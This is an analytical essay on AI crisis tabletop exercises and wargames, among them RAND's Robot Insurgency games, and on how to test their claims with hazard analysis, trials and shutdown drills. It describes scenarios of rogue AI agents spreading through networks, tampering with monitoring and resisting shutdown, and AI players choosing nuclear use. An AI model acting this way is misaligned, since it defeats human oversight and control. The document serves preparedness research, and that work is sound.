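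Officials also argued to the auditors that it is difficult to connect any one game to a particular policy, because games work best in a series and alongside other methods. That is true, but such a series should leave more traces, such as revised rules, new model runs and exercise reports, than a single game would. If an office has held games on the same problem for ten years and has none of these, the difficulty of tracing influence is a poor excuse.

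## What has followed tabletop exercises on AI crises

Research institutes and government agencies have held hundreds of tabletop exercises about AI since 2020. Most concern events that have never happened, such as an AI system that nobody can switch off. Afterwards the organisers publish a list of what the participants thought governments should build or plan. The organisers usually describe their aim as preparedness or education, and a purely educational game needs no follow-up. But most also offer their lists to policymakers, who may take them as evidence of what would work in a crisis.

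### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND's "Day After" games are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. Ten to 16 people play the most senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players have two hours and two turns to agree on advice to the president, and they don't need to prepare.

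*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots and public utilities, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

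The four groups had 50 players: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the 12 players in the third group were analysts, most of them junior, while all 11 in the fourth had worked in government. If both groups asked for the same thing, the habits of one profession probably don't explain the request.

Notetakers recorded what the players wanted to know, which capabilities they lacked, and which "playbooks", or prepared plans, they wished they had. RAND analysts used the notes to list seven issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. Some of these are the analysts' interpretation, because the notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied.

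All four groups wanted to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, to strike back at the rogue AI, and to coordinate with China. As with any result seen four times out of four, the true rate among similar groups could still be slightly under half. Players in only one session pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications networks their plans depended on. That may be the most useful remark anyone made, but it would rank near the bottom in a count of recurring themes.

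Smith and colleagues first conclude that the government must be able to identify an attacker quickly. The designers had built this problem into the scenario by withholding the attacker's identity in the first turn and asking the players how to respond without knowing it. The players themselves worked out why identification mattered so much. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. These responses would be hard to combine, so players also looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres.

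The script for the second turn is the same whatever the players recommend in the first. A group that isolates every suspect data centre on the first day still learns a week later that the agents have spread. The sessions can therefore show which measures people ask for, but not whether those measures would have helped.

### The planned reruns

Smith and colleagues planned later runs in which players might be able to identify the attacker quickly or might start with better-protected infrastructure. Other groups might criticise a prewritten playbook, and RAND would compare results across scenarios. This is close to Bartels's advice for exploratory questions, provided that each rerun changes only one thing. If players who knew the attacker's identity still could not agree on a response, RAND would have a reason to move quick identification down its list of capabilities.

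RAND does not appear to have published either the reruns or the comparison by December 2026, but the series has grown quickly. Rich Girven, one of the organisers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

Two other reports in the *Infinite Potential* series cover different crises. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe the Two Moonshots scenario, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year and an American company claims to have reached it already. Girven says six runs of the scenario pointed to a need for credible technical verification, since players could not tell whether such a claim was true. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten sessions with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes and causes a pandemic. The players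 gave highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

Judging by these reports, RAND has put its effort into covering more crises rather than testing what players said about any one of them. Fifty-two runs of nine scenarios average fewer than six runs each, while the two-version comparison of a space crisis described earlier needed 84 teams. An organisation that has held hundreds of two-hour sessions could run a similar comparison on a single scenario, in which half the groups could identify the attacker and half could not.

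RAND has revised a tabletop exercise quickly before. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise on attacks through computer networks that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995, in evolving versions, using each to refine the concepts. The refinements it describes came from the sessions themselves, so this was a series of games and not a full cycle of research, but it shows how little time a second version needs.

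Delaying a rerun also makes it harder to compare with the original game. Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 or early 2026, and its designers told players to assume that technology had barely changed since the day they played. A rerun in 2027 would need a new date and more capable AI, so it could no longer change only one feature of the game.

Funding and ownership may explain part of the gap. RAND began the series on its own initiative and pays for it from its own income and donations. This protects its independence, but it also means no official commissioned the Robot Insurgency sessions to inform a decision. Smith and colleagues name no agency that has taken up any item on their lists.

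### An idea that an analyst checked

A later study did examine one of the players' ideas, possibly by coincidence. In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack, with suggestions ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In November 2025 Michael Vermeer, who had worked on the Robot Insurgency report, published an analysis of such measures, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). It considers nuclear explosions in space to burn out electronics, a worldwide shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one.

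The numbers for the first option are discouraging. One explosion produces a pulse of more than 75 percent of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Even then, the pulse might not do enough damage. A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the strength of the field tenfold, and Vermeer thinks that large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. The pulse would also look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear attack on them. The other two options are little better. The internet has too many redundant routes to shut down completely, and a program built to hunt the AI might itself escape control. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread around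 the world.

Players in a discussion can propose a pulse weapon without anyone counting the warheads it would need. Vermeer counted them, and this was a real test because the analysis could have supported the idea. But the paper's summary and introduction do not mention the RAND sessions, and Vermeer cites an earlier proposal to use a pulse against a rogue AI, so a reader cannot conclude that the question came from the players.

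RAND could easily use this result in another game by telling the next group of players that the pulse might require 150 nuclear weapons and provoke a nuclear war, then recording what they ask for instead.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a shutdown plan like the one the players requested. It distinguishes accidents, in which AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them, from cases in which an AI deliberately resists control. For accidents, it proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Against a hostile AI, the authorities would take increasingly severe measures, up to cutting off electricity, and would have to eliminate the threat before lifting them, because otherwise the AI could start again.

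Gruetzemacher builds this framework on earlier planning papers, several of them from RAND. The Robot Insurgency sessions suggest where it might fail. The right response depends on whether the incident is an accident or an attack, but the players said they could not tell which they faced and wanted a way to find out. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework, but argues that the response should still work when both are poor. Officials could test that claim in a tabletop exercise in which the first diagnosis is wrong.

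### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, that are racing to build radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form role-playing game, and its designers gave it a fixed structure at a workshop in Oxford in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each, more than twice as long as a RAND session.

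The findings come from the game's three senior facilitators. A specialist asked them structured questions about what policymakers need to know, what kept happening in the games, and how their own views had changed. They listed twelve recurring patterns. Theft of AI models or of the secrets behind them was among the most common events. Companies emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the side losing the race often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

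Forty-three games is a large number for this field. If models had been stolen in every one of them, the 95% lower bound on the rate would be about 93%, but only for games with these facilitators and rules. Some of the patterns depend heavily on the rules. For example, the facilitators found that disruptions to the supply of computer chips slow AI development without stopping it. Whoever runs the game decides how much a lost chip factory delays a team, so this finding partly reflects the game's design. The finding about companies and safety is better suited to testing because it concerns players' choices, which researchers could compare with what real companies tell governments and how they spend their money.

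The game stayed largely the same over the four years, but the facilitators changed their minds. They became much more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. In what Perla called a Cycle of Learning, such a change in thinking is a legitimate result. But it is weak evidence about the world, because three people who had spent 200 hours in a simulated race would probably find its lessons convincing even if the simulation were wrong.

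Besides exploring possible futures, the game is meant to make people more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that, over the years, players arrived knowing more about these risks. Little of this increase can be credited to the game, since players had the knowledge before they played and ChatGPT was released during the period. In 2024 the team said an evaluation of the game's effect on participants was forthcoming. It would be most convincing if the team questioned players before the game, just afterwards and some months later, and asked the same questions of people still waiting for a place.

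### Three European governments

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, took the "Day After" format to Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session per country, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

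The scenario gave the cabinet a conflict of interest. Criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure of governance and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Any influence the cabinet has over the first company does not help it deal with this release.

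Participants spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis or an ordinary cybersecurity problem, so they wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. They also wanted their own technical experts, because in the scenario the only assessment of the model's risks came from its developer. American players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency wanted similar things.

Holding the same session in three countries is a reasonable way to see whether other officials raise the same concern. But with one session per country, a difference between France and Germany could easily come from the particular people who took part. The agreement with the American sessions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all the sessions put players in a crisis they are not equipped for and record what they say they lack. One would expect that format to produce lists of missing expertise.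 Agreement between a game and a model that share their tables adds little for the same reason.

The request for thresholds is specific enough to test in another session. Half the groups would receive agreed thresholds with their briefing, and observers would time each group's first decision. If the groups with thresholds were no faster, or were faster but made worse decisions, governments would find out before writing the thresholds into a plan. The report came out in July 2026, so it is too early to fault anyone for not having run this test.

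### Sessions that led to a document

Members of a working group on AI risk at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, believed that policymakers knew little about what loss of control over AI would involve. IST tested this belief in two tabletop exercises, which confirmed a gap in policymakers' knowledge, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026).

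The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a tabletop exercise held in April 2025 during a technology symposium in Washington. Players represented the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and other bodies. They had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and a report that China might have reached AGI. One participant said afterwards that no plan or manual existed for any of it.

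As IST had promised, the session informed its next phase of research. The 2026 paper draws on the two tabletop exercises, four closed discussions and interviews. It proposes seven warning signs, including deception and attempts to avoid being shut down, and a scale from level 0 (no signs anywhere) to level 5 (control has failed and harm is widespread). The evidence for the signs comes from experiments and incidents with real AI systems. The sessions mainly supported the case that policymakers needed such a scale.

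The exercises were a rather loose test of whether policymakers understood the risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what result would have shown that policymakers understood it well enough. People who attend a technology symposium probably know more about AI than most officials, so a gap in their understanding would suggest a larger one among officials. But a short questionnaire given to a sample of officials would have tested this more directly, and IST could have repeated it a year later.

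The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) produced something closer to an operational plan. It held two tabletop exercises with AI companies and other agencies in 2024, in Virginia in June and San Francisco in September. These contributed to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems.

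CISA could move so quickly partly because it could add the participants' comments directly to its own playbook, whereas RAND has to persuade someone else to write one. Both events were still only discussions. Companies may agree in a discussion to report an attack within a day, then find during a real attack that their lawyers need a week. An unannounced exercise, in which real response teams send reports through the real channels, would reveal such a delay.

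In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, also helped to host a full day of scenarios in spring 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the Centre for International Governance Innovation's report on the session, presents its findings as preliminary and as a basis for more detailed planning. Since the Privy Council Office took part, some of that planning may have happened inside the government.

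### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit in California, uses both games and quantitative models, so it has most of the parts of a research cycle within one organisation. It is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. The project says that about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario. In these exercises, players take the roles of governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. A session can last six hours or more, and the facilitator often has to rule immediately on an unexpected move.

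The acknowledgement documents a link from the games to the scenario, but it covers the games as a group, so readers can't trace a particular event in the story to a particular session or see which ideas the writers rejected after playing them out.

The link between the games and the project's numerical forecasts is weaker. The forecasts rest mainly on trends in what AI systems can do and on estimates of how much AI speeds up research. A player's decision to hide a dangerous result or to strike a rival's data centre has no obvious place in such a calculation. The forecasts could more easily influence the games, since a facilitator who has to decide how fast a company progresses with twice the computing power can take a figure from them. To show that the games inform the forecasts, the project would need to publish a specific change, such as a lower estimate of research speed because players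 repeatedly slowed down to check their AI, along with some evidence that real companies would do the same.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race to AGI. In its model, accumulating risks such as misuse and proliferation can create conditions for cooperation. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found cooperation hard to achieve, so the model and the exercise could be used to check each other. Both would first need the same assumptions about what each side knows and how much it values winning.

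The project's forecasts name dates and capabilities, so events will eventually test them. The organisers could test its games in the same way by asking players to write down what they expect real governments and companies to do over the following year, and later comparing the answers with what happened.

### The four tests applied to AI programmes

The table covers published evidence in the middle columns and keeps possible unpublished work separate.

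| Programme | Traced to a particular game? | Could a test have gone against it? | Public record? | Did a result change something later? | What may exist unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Yes, four runs | One idea faced a technical analysis, but not demonstrably because of the game | Yes | Not shown | Reruns, comparisons across scenarios, advice to agencies |
| Intelligence Rising | To 43 games as a group | Not shown | Yes, the facilitators' conclusions | The facilitators' views changed, without an outside test | Notes from games, the evaluation of participants |
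| Germany, the Netherlands and France | Yes, one session in each country | Not shown | Yes | Not shown | New thresholds or plans in the three governments |
| IST | Yes, two sessions | The sessions tested a belief, but loosely | Yes | They contributed to a warning scale | Notes from the sessions |
| CISA | Yes, two sessions | Only in discussion | Yes, the playbook | Yes, a new plan, but not because of an outside test | Experience of using the playbook in real incidents |
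| AI Futures Project | To about 25 games as a group | Not shown for the games | Yes, the scenario and forecasts | The games informed the scenario | Notes linking games to events in the scenario |

The public record doesn't show a full cycle for any of these programmes. CISA comes closest, with two sessions and a plan, but all of its evidence comes from discussion. For Robot Insurgency, a relevant analysis exists, but nobody has publicly connected it to a game.

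Some of the missing work may well exist unpublished. Officials who took part may have started a plan afterward, and governments have good reasons not to publish their weaknesses. AI companies may also hold sessions that outsiders never hear about. But secrecy explains less of the gap here than it does for the Navy's Halsey Alfa. RAND published the scenario, the players' backgrounds and lists of what they wanted, so it could probably publish a rerun of the same scenario.

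### Judging the programmes by their own aims

Girven writes that the goal of RAND's series is "not prediction but preparedness". That is a reasonable aim, because nobody can hold an exercise against an AGI that does not exist, and an official who has spent two hours thinking about a crisis is probably better prepared than one who has not. The sessions are also cheap enough to run for many people.

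But RAND claims somewhat more than this. It says the games include testing strategies, and Girven calls the sessions a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI. He also refers to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, whose work showed that control depends on feedback. Players get feedback from one another and from the facilitator, but because the script is fixed, they get none from it on their strategies.

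Researchers could also look for signs of preparedness. A year after the Robot Insurgency report, RAND could check which of the report's seven capabilities and five playbooks any agency had begun to develop. It could ask the 17 players with government experience whether they had done anything differently at work. To find out whether practice helps, it could also compare new groups with groups that had played once before, using a crisis that neither had seen.

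CISA met its aim of producing a playbook, and IST delivered the research it had promised. The European organisers wanted to help senior officials engage practically with AI risks, and 45 to 60 officials did so for one session, although this is a low bar. Intelligence Rising has explored many possible futures, but whether it has raised players' awareness has to be judged from the evaluation. The defence that exercises are meant to prepare people rather than predict events is least useful to the AI Futures Project, which does try to predict.

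## How claims from AI exercises could be tested

A tabletop exercise about a rogue AI depends on many smaller assumptions, and researchers can test some of them before any such AI exists. They can use hazard analysis and quantitative forecasts in place of the Navy's models, and live drills and trials with real people in place of its exercises at sea. Reports of real AI incidents are the closest equivalent to evidence from combat.

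### Hazard analysis and forecasts

Engineers use hazard analysis to find out how a system could cause harm before it does. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts one such method from safety-critical industries to systems that include AI. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and how each controller learns what is happening. Finally, the analyst looks for orders that would be unsafe and works out what could cause them.

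In RAND's Robot Insurgency sessions, players wanted to shut down selected machines. The method would treat officials as the controller, the companies that can disconnect machines as the means of carrying out orders, and network monitoring as the source of feedback. An analyst would soon ask what happens if the AI has tampered with the monitoring so that officials believe running machines are offline.

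Hazard analysis can uncover a problem like this, but it does not measure how likely the problem is. Barrett and colleagues have so far studied only a simple arrangement, without groups of AI agents or AI that modifies its own training. They call the method's use for AGI an open question, for which there can be no evidence yet.

Forecasts supply probabilities, and events can prove them wrong. Experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted the results of a trial in which beginners did laboratory work with or without AI. They expected 27% of those with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the main series of tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

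### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested an assumption behind any scenario in which an amateur makes a dangerous virus with AI's help. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), and the other 76 to have access to the internet only.

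For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the central sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. If the 27% forecast had been right, about 21 people with AI would have done so. The results therefore contradict the forecast of how many beginners would succeed, at least among those using AI.

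The trial is much weaker evidence on how much AI helps. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial's 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the results are consistent with either a large benefit or a large handicap. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

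The results for smaller steps were more informative. About 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group grew cells successfully, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

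If a scenario has a beginner producing a virus with help from a 2025 chatbot, its designer should treat that event as unlikely. The trial gives no reason to change scenarios about trained biologists or newer AI. Participants were given a stocked laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials.

### Live drills and reported incidents

In a live drill, the people who would handle an emergency respond to a simulated one through their real channels. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that AI developers practise their emergency procedures regularly. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. No developer or government appears to have published the results of a live drill for a loss-of-control incident.

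In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system until the cause is found. A drill can show whether the staff on duty can find this plan, whether they have the authority to carry it out, and how long they take, but not how a hostile AI would react to them.

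Real incidents involve real AI, and some laws now require developers to report them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, note that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents it covers. They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, while "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

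Designers could replace guesses about detection and containment times with measurements from reports of deviations. But these reports leave out incidents that nobody noticed. If a company noticed half its incidents within a day and never noticed the others, its reports would make it look as if it detected every incident within a day. Also, a method that stops one faulty agent may fail against thousands.

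### Do AI players escalate because of the model or the game?

When AI systems play a wargame, researchers can repeat it hundreds of times and change one feature at a time. Such experiments could settle a current disagreement about nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three LLMs play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models chose from a list of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

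In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran three small games and got a different result. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. In the first game, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. In the third, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

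League and Dawson suggest that escalation by AI models depends on the objectives a game sets, not on the models' disposition. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had attributed it to the models' training texts, which contain much about coercion and nuclear strategy.

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If AI players used nuclear weapons in 95% of all such games, two games in a row without them would happen about once in 400 attempts. League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players described moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and in the first two games they set their own goals. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

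*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight LLMs to questions about nuclear policy. The models had to choose from a list of options, yet they chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers about escalation. Such a list is therefore not enough to produce Payne's result.

However, the gap between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. If each of two players had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, at least one would do so in about 48% of games.

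Payne's results also show how much the scenario matters. One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested escalated more when the scenario centred on coercion.

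Instructions can also change how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) cut a small model's average escalation score by 57% by asking it to think privately about de-escalation before each move.

To separate the explanations, League and Dawson propose a few hundred games using one scenario and one fixed version of a model. Researchers would vary whether the model chooses from a list and whether the designers set its goals, which makes four combinations. With 300 games, they could compare 150 with assigned goals to 150 without, and would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points, such as 42% against 58%. They would need more games to test whether assigned goals matter only when the model also has a list, because 300 games would reliably reveal such a combined effect only if it were about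 twice as large.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses an even tighter design. Its nine models receive the same history of nine rounds and decide only the tenth. Only the language of the prompt varies, so earlier moves cannot explain any difference. As in any scripted game, the opponent never responds to a model's moves.

### Why repeating one model does not remove its bias

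Repetition is necessary because LLMs often give different answers to the same question. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. But repetition removes only random variation, not bias. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher's scale with a thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight however often the butcher weighs the steak.

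Suppose human leaders would use nuclear weapons in 20% of crises of a certain kind, and a model does so in 60%. After 100 games, the 95% confidence interval for the model's rate runs from about 50% to 70%. After 10,000 games, it runs from 59% to 61%. The additional games make the estimate of the model's rate more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the human rate of 20%.

Whether this is a problem depends on the question. A government that plans to use that model as an adviser needs to know the 60% figure. To predict human leaders, researchers have to compare the model with something outside it. Running other models would help, but models trained on similar texts may share the same bias.

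League and Dawson suggest comparing AI players with human players, with the best strategies in game theory, and with history. History is a difficult standard because a model may repeat what it has read. In one set of their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game, and running more games would probably have produced the same result.

Designers of tabletop exercises with human players could also vary the objectives. In Intelligence Rising, the side losing the AI race often used force. If the designers told half the groups to win the race and the other half only to keep their country safe, they could see how much of this conflict came from the instructions.

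### Could a government shut down selected systems in time?

In all four Robot Insurgency sessions, players doubted that the US government could carry out the shutdown they wanted. Smith and colleagues report that players did not know which machines were most at risk or how officials would coordinate with the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, in case a compromised machine did not respond to commands.

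To test this, analysts first need a number that separates success from failure. Except where a source is named, the figures below are invented. Suppose an AI controls 1,000 systems when the first alert arrives, and the number doubles every 12 hours. After t hours it controls

N(t) = 1,000 × 2^(t/12).

That makes 4,000 systems after 24 hours and 64,000 after 72. Suppose also that companies can disconnect 1,000 systems an hour once they have an order. The number of compromised systems grows by about 5.8% an hour (ln 2 / 12). The companies can reduce that number only while it is below about 17,300, because above that level more than 1,000 new ones appear every hour. The AI reaches that level after about 49 hours.

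| Time until companies act | Compromised systems by then | Further time to disconnect them all |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4,000 | 4.5 hours |
| 36 hours | 8,000 | 11 hours |
| 48 hours | 16,000 | 45 hours |
| 72 hours | 64,000 | Impossible at this speed |

If the companies worked twice as fast, the deadline would move by only 12 hours, from 49 hours to 61. If a government took 72 hours to act, the companies would have to work almost four times as fast. If the government acted a day sooner, their existing speed would be just enough. A drill should therefore first measure how long the government takes to decide.

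The organisers could put a harmless marker program on a few hundred machines that companies volunteered, then alert the officials on duty without warning. They would record when officials recognised an emergency, when someone with authority ordered a shutdown, and when the companies began to act. They would also count the machines that companies disconnected by mistake, because the players wanted a selective shutdown.

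Officials could not wait to act until they understood the cause. If finding it took even one week, the AI would control about 16 million systems according to the formula, assuming there were that many vulnerable systems.

The organisers should decide beforehand that a delay of more than 49 hours counts against the plan. One slow response might be bad luck. But if at least half of all such responses would meet the 49-hour deadline, five drills, each with different people on duty, would all miss it no more than about 3% of the time.

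A drill also differs from a real crisis. Officials may give the order sooner because disconnecting a volunteer's test machine does little harm, or later because nobody is in danger. A hostile AI might resist or interfere with communications, but the marker program does not, so a failed drill would be more informative than a successful one.

No drill can measure how fast such an AI would spread. If the number of systems doubled every six hours instead of every 12, the deadline would fall from 49 hours to 19. Researchers would have to estimate the rate from how past malicious software spread or from tests with real AI agents on an isolated network.

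Detection also matters. If the companies missed 5% of 4,000 compromised systems, the remaining 200 would grow back to 4,000 in about 52 hours.

If the drills show a typical delay of 60 hours, the designers should drop the fixed second turn from the next game. The facilitator would instead tell players that an ordinary shutdown will begin when the AI controls 32,000 systems, which is too late. Players could then consider a wider shutdown that includes uninfected machines, with the estimate of economic damage that earlier groups had asked for.

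Half the groups could also have a duty officer with advance authority to order a shutdown, which cuts the delay to 20 hours. If those groups still overrule the officer because they fear the economic damage, faster procedures alone will not solve the problem. If the original drills had shown a 20-hour delay for everyone, designers of the next game could assume that the shutdown begins in time and have players decide which services to restore first.

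### Testing parts of a catastrophe that has never happened

The most basic objection is that there is no past case to compare with. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any scenario is, and found no generally accepted definition of loss of control. Without data on the whole catastrophe, drills cannot show how often it would happen, however many are run.

Testing the steps of a scenario separately can still show that the scenario is unlikely. If a catastrophe scenario requires an AI to escape, spread and outlast a shutdown, it cannot be more likely than the least likely of these steps. Good evidence that one step almost never happens would therefore count against the whole scenario, even if nobody had tested the others. But a different series of steps might lead to the same catastrophe, and evidence that every step is possible would not show that the scenario is likely.

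The parts may also depend on one another. An AI capable enough to escape is probably better than average at surviving a shutdown, so the shutdown success rate from ordinary incidents would be too optimistic. Barrett and colleagues point out that harm can arise even when every component works as intended. Researchers should therefore use hazard analysis to look for dangerous combinations before deciding which parts to test separately.

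AI developers replace their models within months. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the last weeks of the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the same month Payne published tests of GPT-5.2. League and Dawson want researchers to store models locally to keep them from changing halfway through a study, but this may exclude the most capable models.

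Results about institutions probably stay valid longer than results about AI itself. If officials take 60 hours because nobody knows who has the authority to act, a new model will not change that. Researchers can retest results about AI by repeating the same method with new models. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios, prompts and answers, so their tests are fairly easy to repeat.

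Much of the other evidence belongs to companies. Somani and colleagues found that detecting a loss of control depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and that outsiders' checks are limited. Companies also plan for crises in private. Curi (2026) reports such planning as a scoop in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, which suggests that the companies had not publicised it. Companies could still report how long a drill took without explaining how to defeat their defences.

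No single organisation has the authority, money and data to run the whole cycle. League and Dawson think their programme would need wargaming institutions, universities, AI developers and national laboratories to cooperate. The laboratory trial shows that shared sponsorship can work on a smaller scale. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

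A shutdown drill would need a government agency among its sponsors, because only real officials can show how long officials take to decide.
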